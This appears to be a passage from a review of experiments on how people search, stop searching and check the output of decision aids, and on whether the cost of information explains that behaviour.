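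The items appeared in one of three orders. The first put the most important items at the start. The second put some fairly important items early and the most important ones only after a dull stretch. The third was random. One group had no assistant, a second received short summaries of the main point, and a third received summaries that kept the details.

People with either version of the assistant opened about nine more items and switched between the two options more often. They also chose the better option an estimated 18 percentage points more often on average, and the benefit was larger when the order was random. The assistant added no evidence of its own, so it must have helped people find more evidence or make better use of what they found.

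The extra search cost more points than the added accuracy was worth, though. Nine items cost 27 or 28 points. An 18-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning 50 points is worth only nine points, and even going from a coin toss to certainty would be worth only 25. Participants could also earn a bonus for picking out the most valuable items, which may have recovered some of the cost. If they searched until more information no longer seemed worth its price, they must have valued a right answer at more than the 50 points it earned, or misjudged how useful the next item would be. Being asked what they still needed to know may also have prompted them to keep searching.

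In Quan and Chin's experiment, people stopped within the range the researchers considered best in 44% of scenarios with short summaries and 42% with detailed ones. That difference is too small to show that short summaries helped, though with only about 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Quan and Chin think shorter summaries do help people stop at the right time. Some participants said they stopped when "the summary made sense", while some who received detailed summaries wanted to read everything.

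### How much the cost of looking explains

Several findings from other tasks fit the idea that people weigh the cost of looking against its benefit. Operators of the simulated life-support system completed fewer of the necessary steps when a check was harder. People in the maze experiments caught more of an AI's mistakes when a highlighted path made its answer easier to check, and when a correct answer earned them more money.

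The account is easy to fit to such results because nobody observes c directly. If a person checks a great deal, a researcher can always say that c is low for them or that they care about being right. A real test requires changing the cost of checking, the reward or the aid's accuracy and predicting what will happen. The maze experiments did this for the reward and the difficulty of checking, and Strickland and colleagues did it for accuracy. None of the experiments described here measured a person's cost of information in one task and used it to predict that person's checking in another.

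Some results are hard to explain by the cost of checking. Operators of the life-support system who had seen an early failure went on checking almost everything even after they trusted the aid again. Recruiters who knew that their algorithm was almost always right still opened about as much of each application as recruiters who had no algorithm. Habit, instructions to check, or a wish to do the job properly could explain these results better than a weighing of costs and benefits. Counting these motives as benefits of checking would make the model fit almost any amount of checking.

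In a rational inattention model, the cost applies to what people take in, not to what they open, so someone who clicks on a reading and ignores it has acquired no information. The model therefore allows for the life-support operators who opened the nitrogen flow reading and remembered a normal value, but it doesn't explain why they clicked, unless they did so only because the experimenters had told them to.
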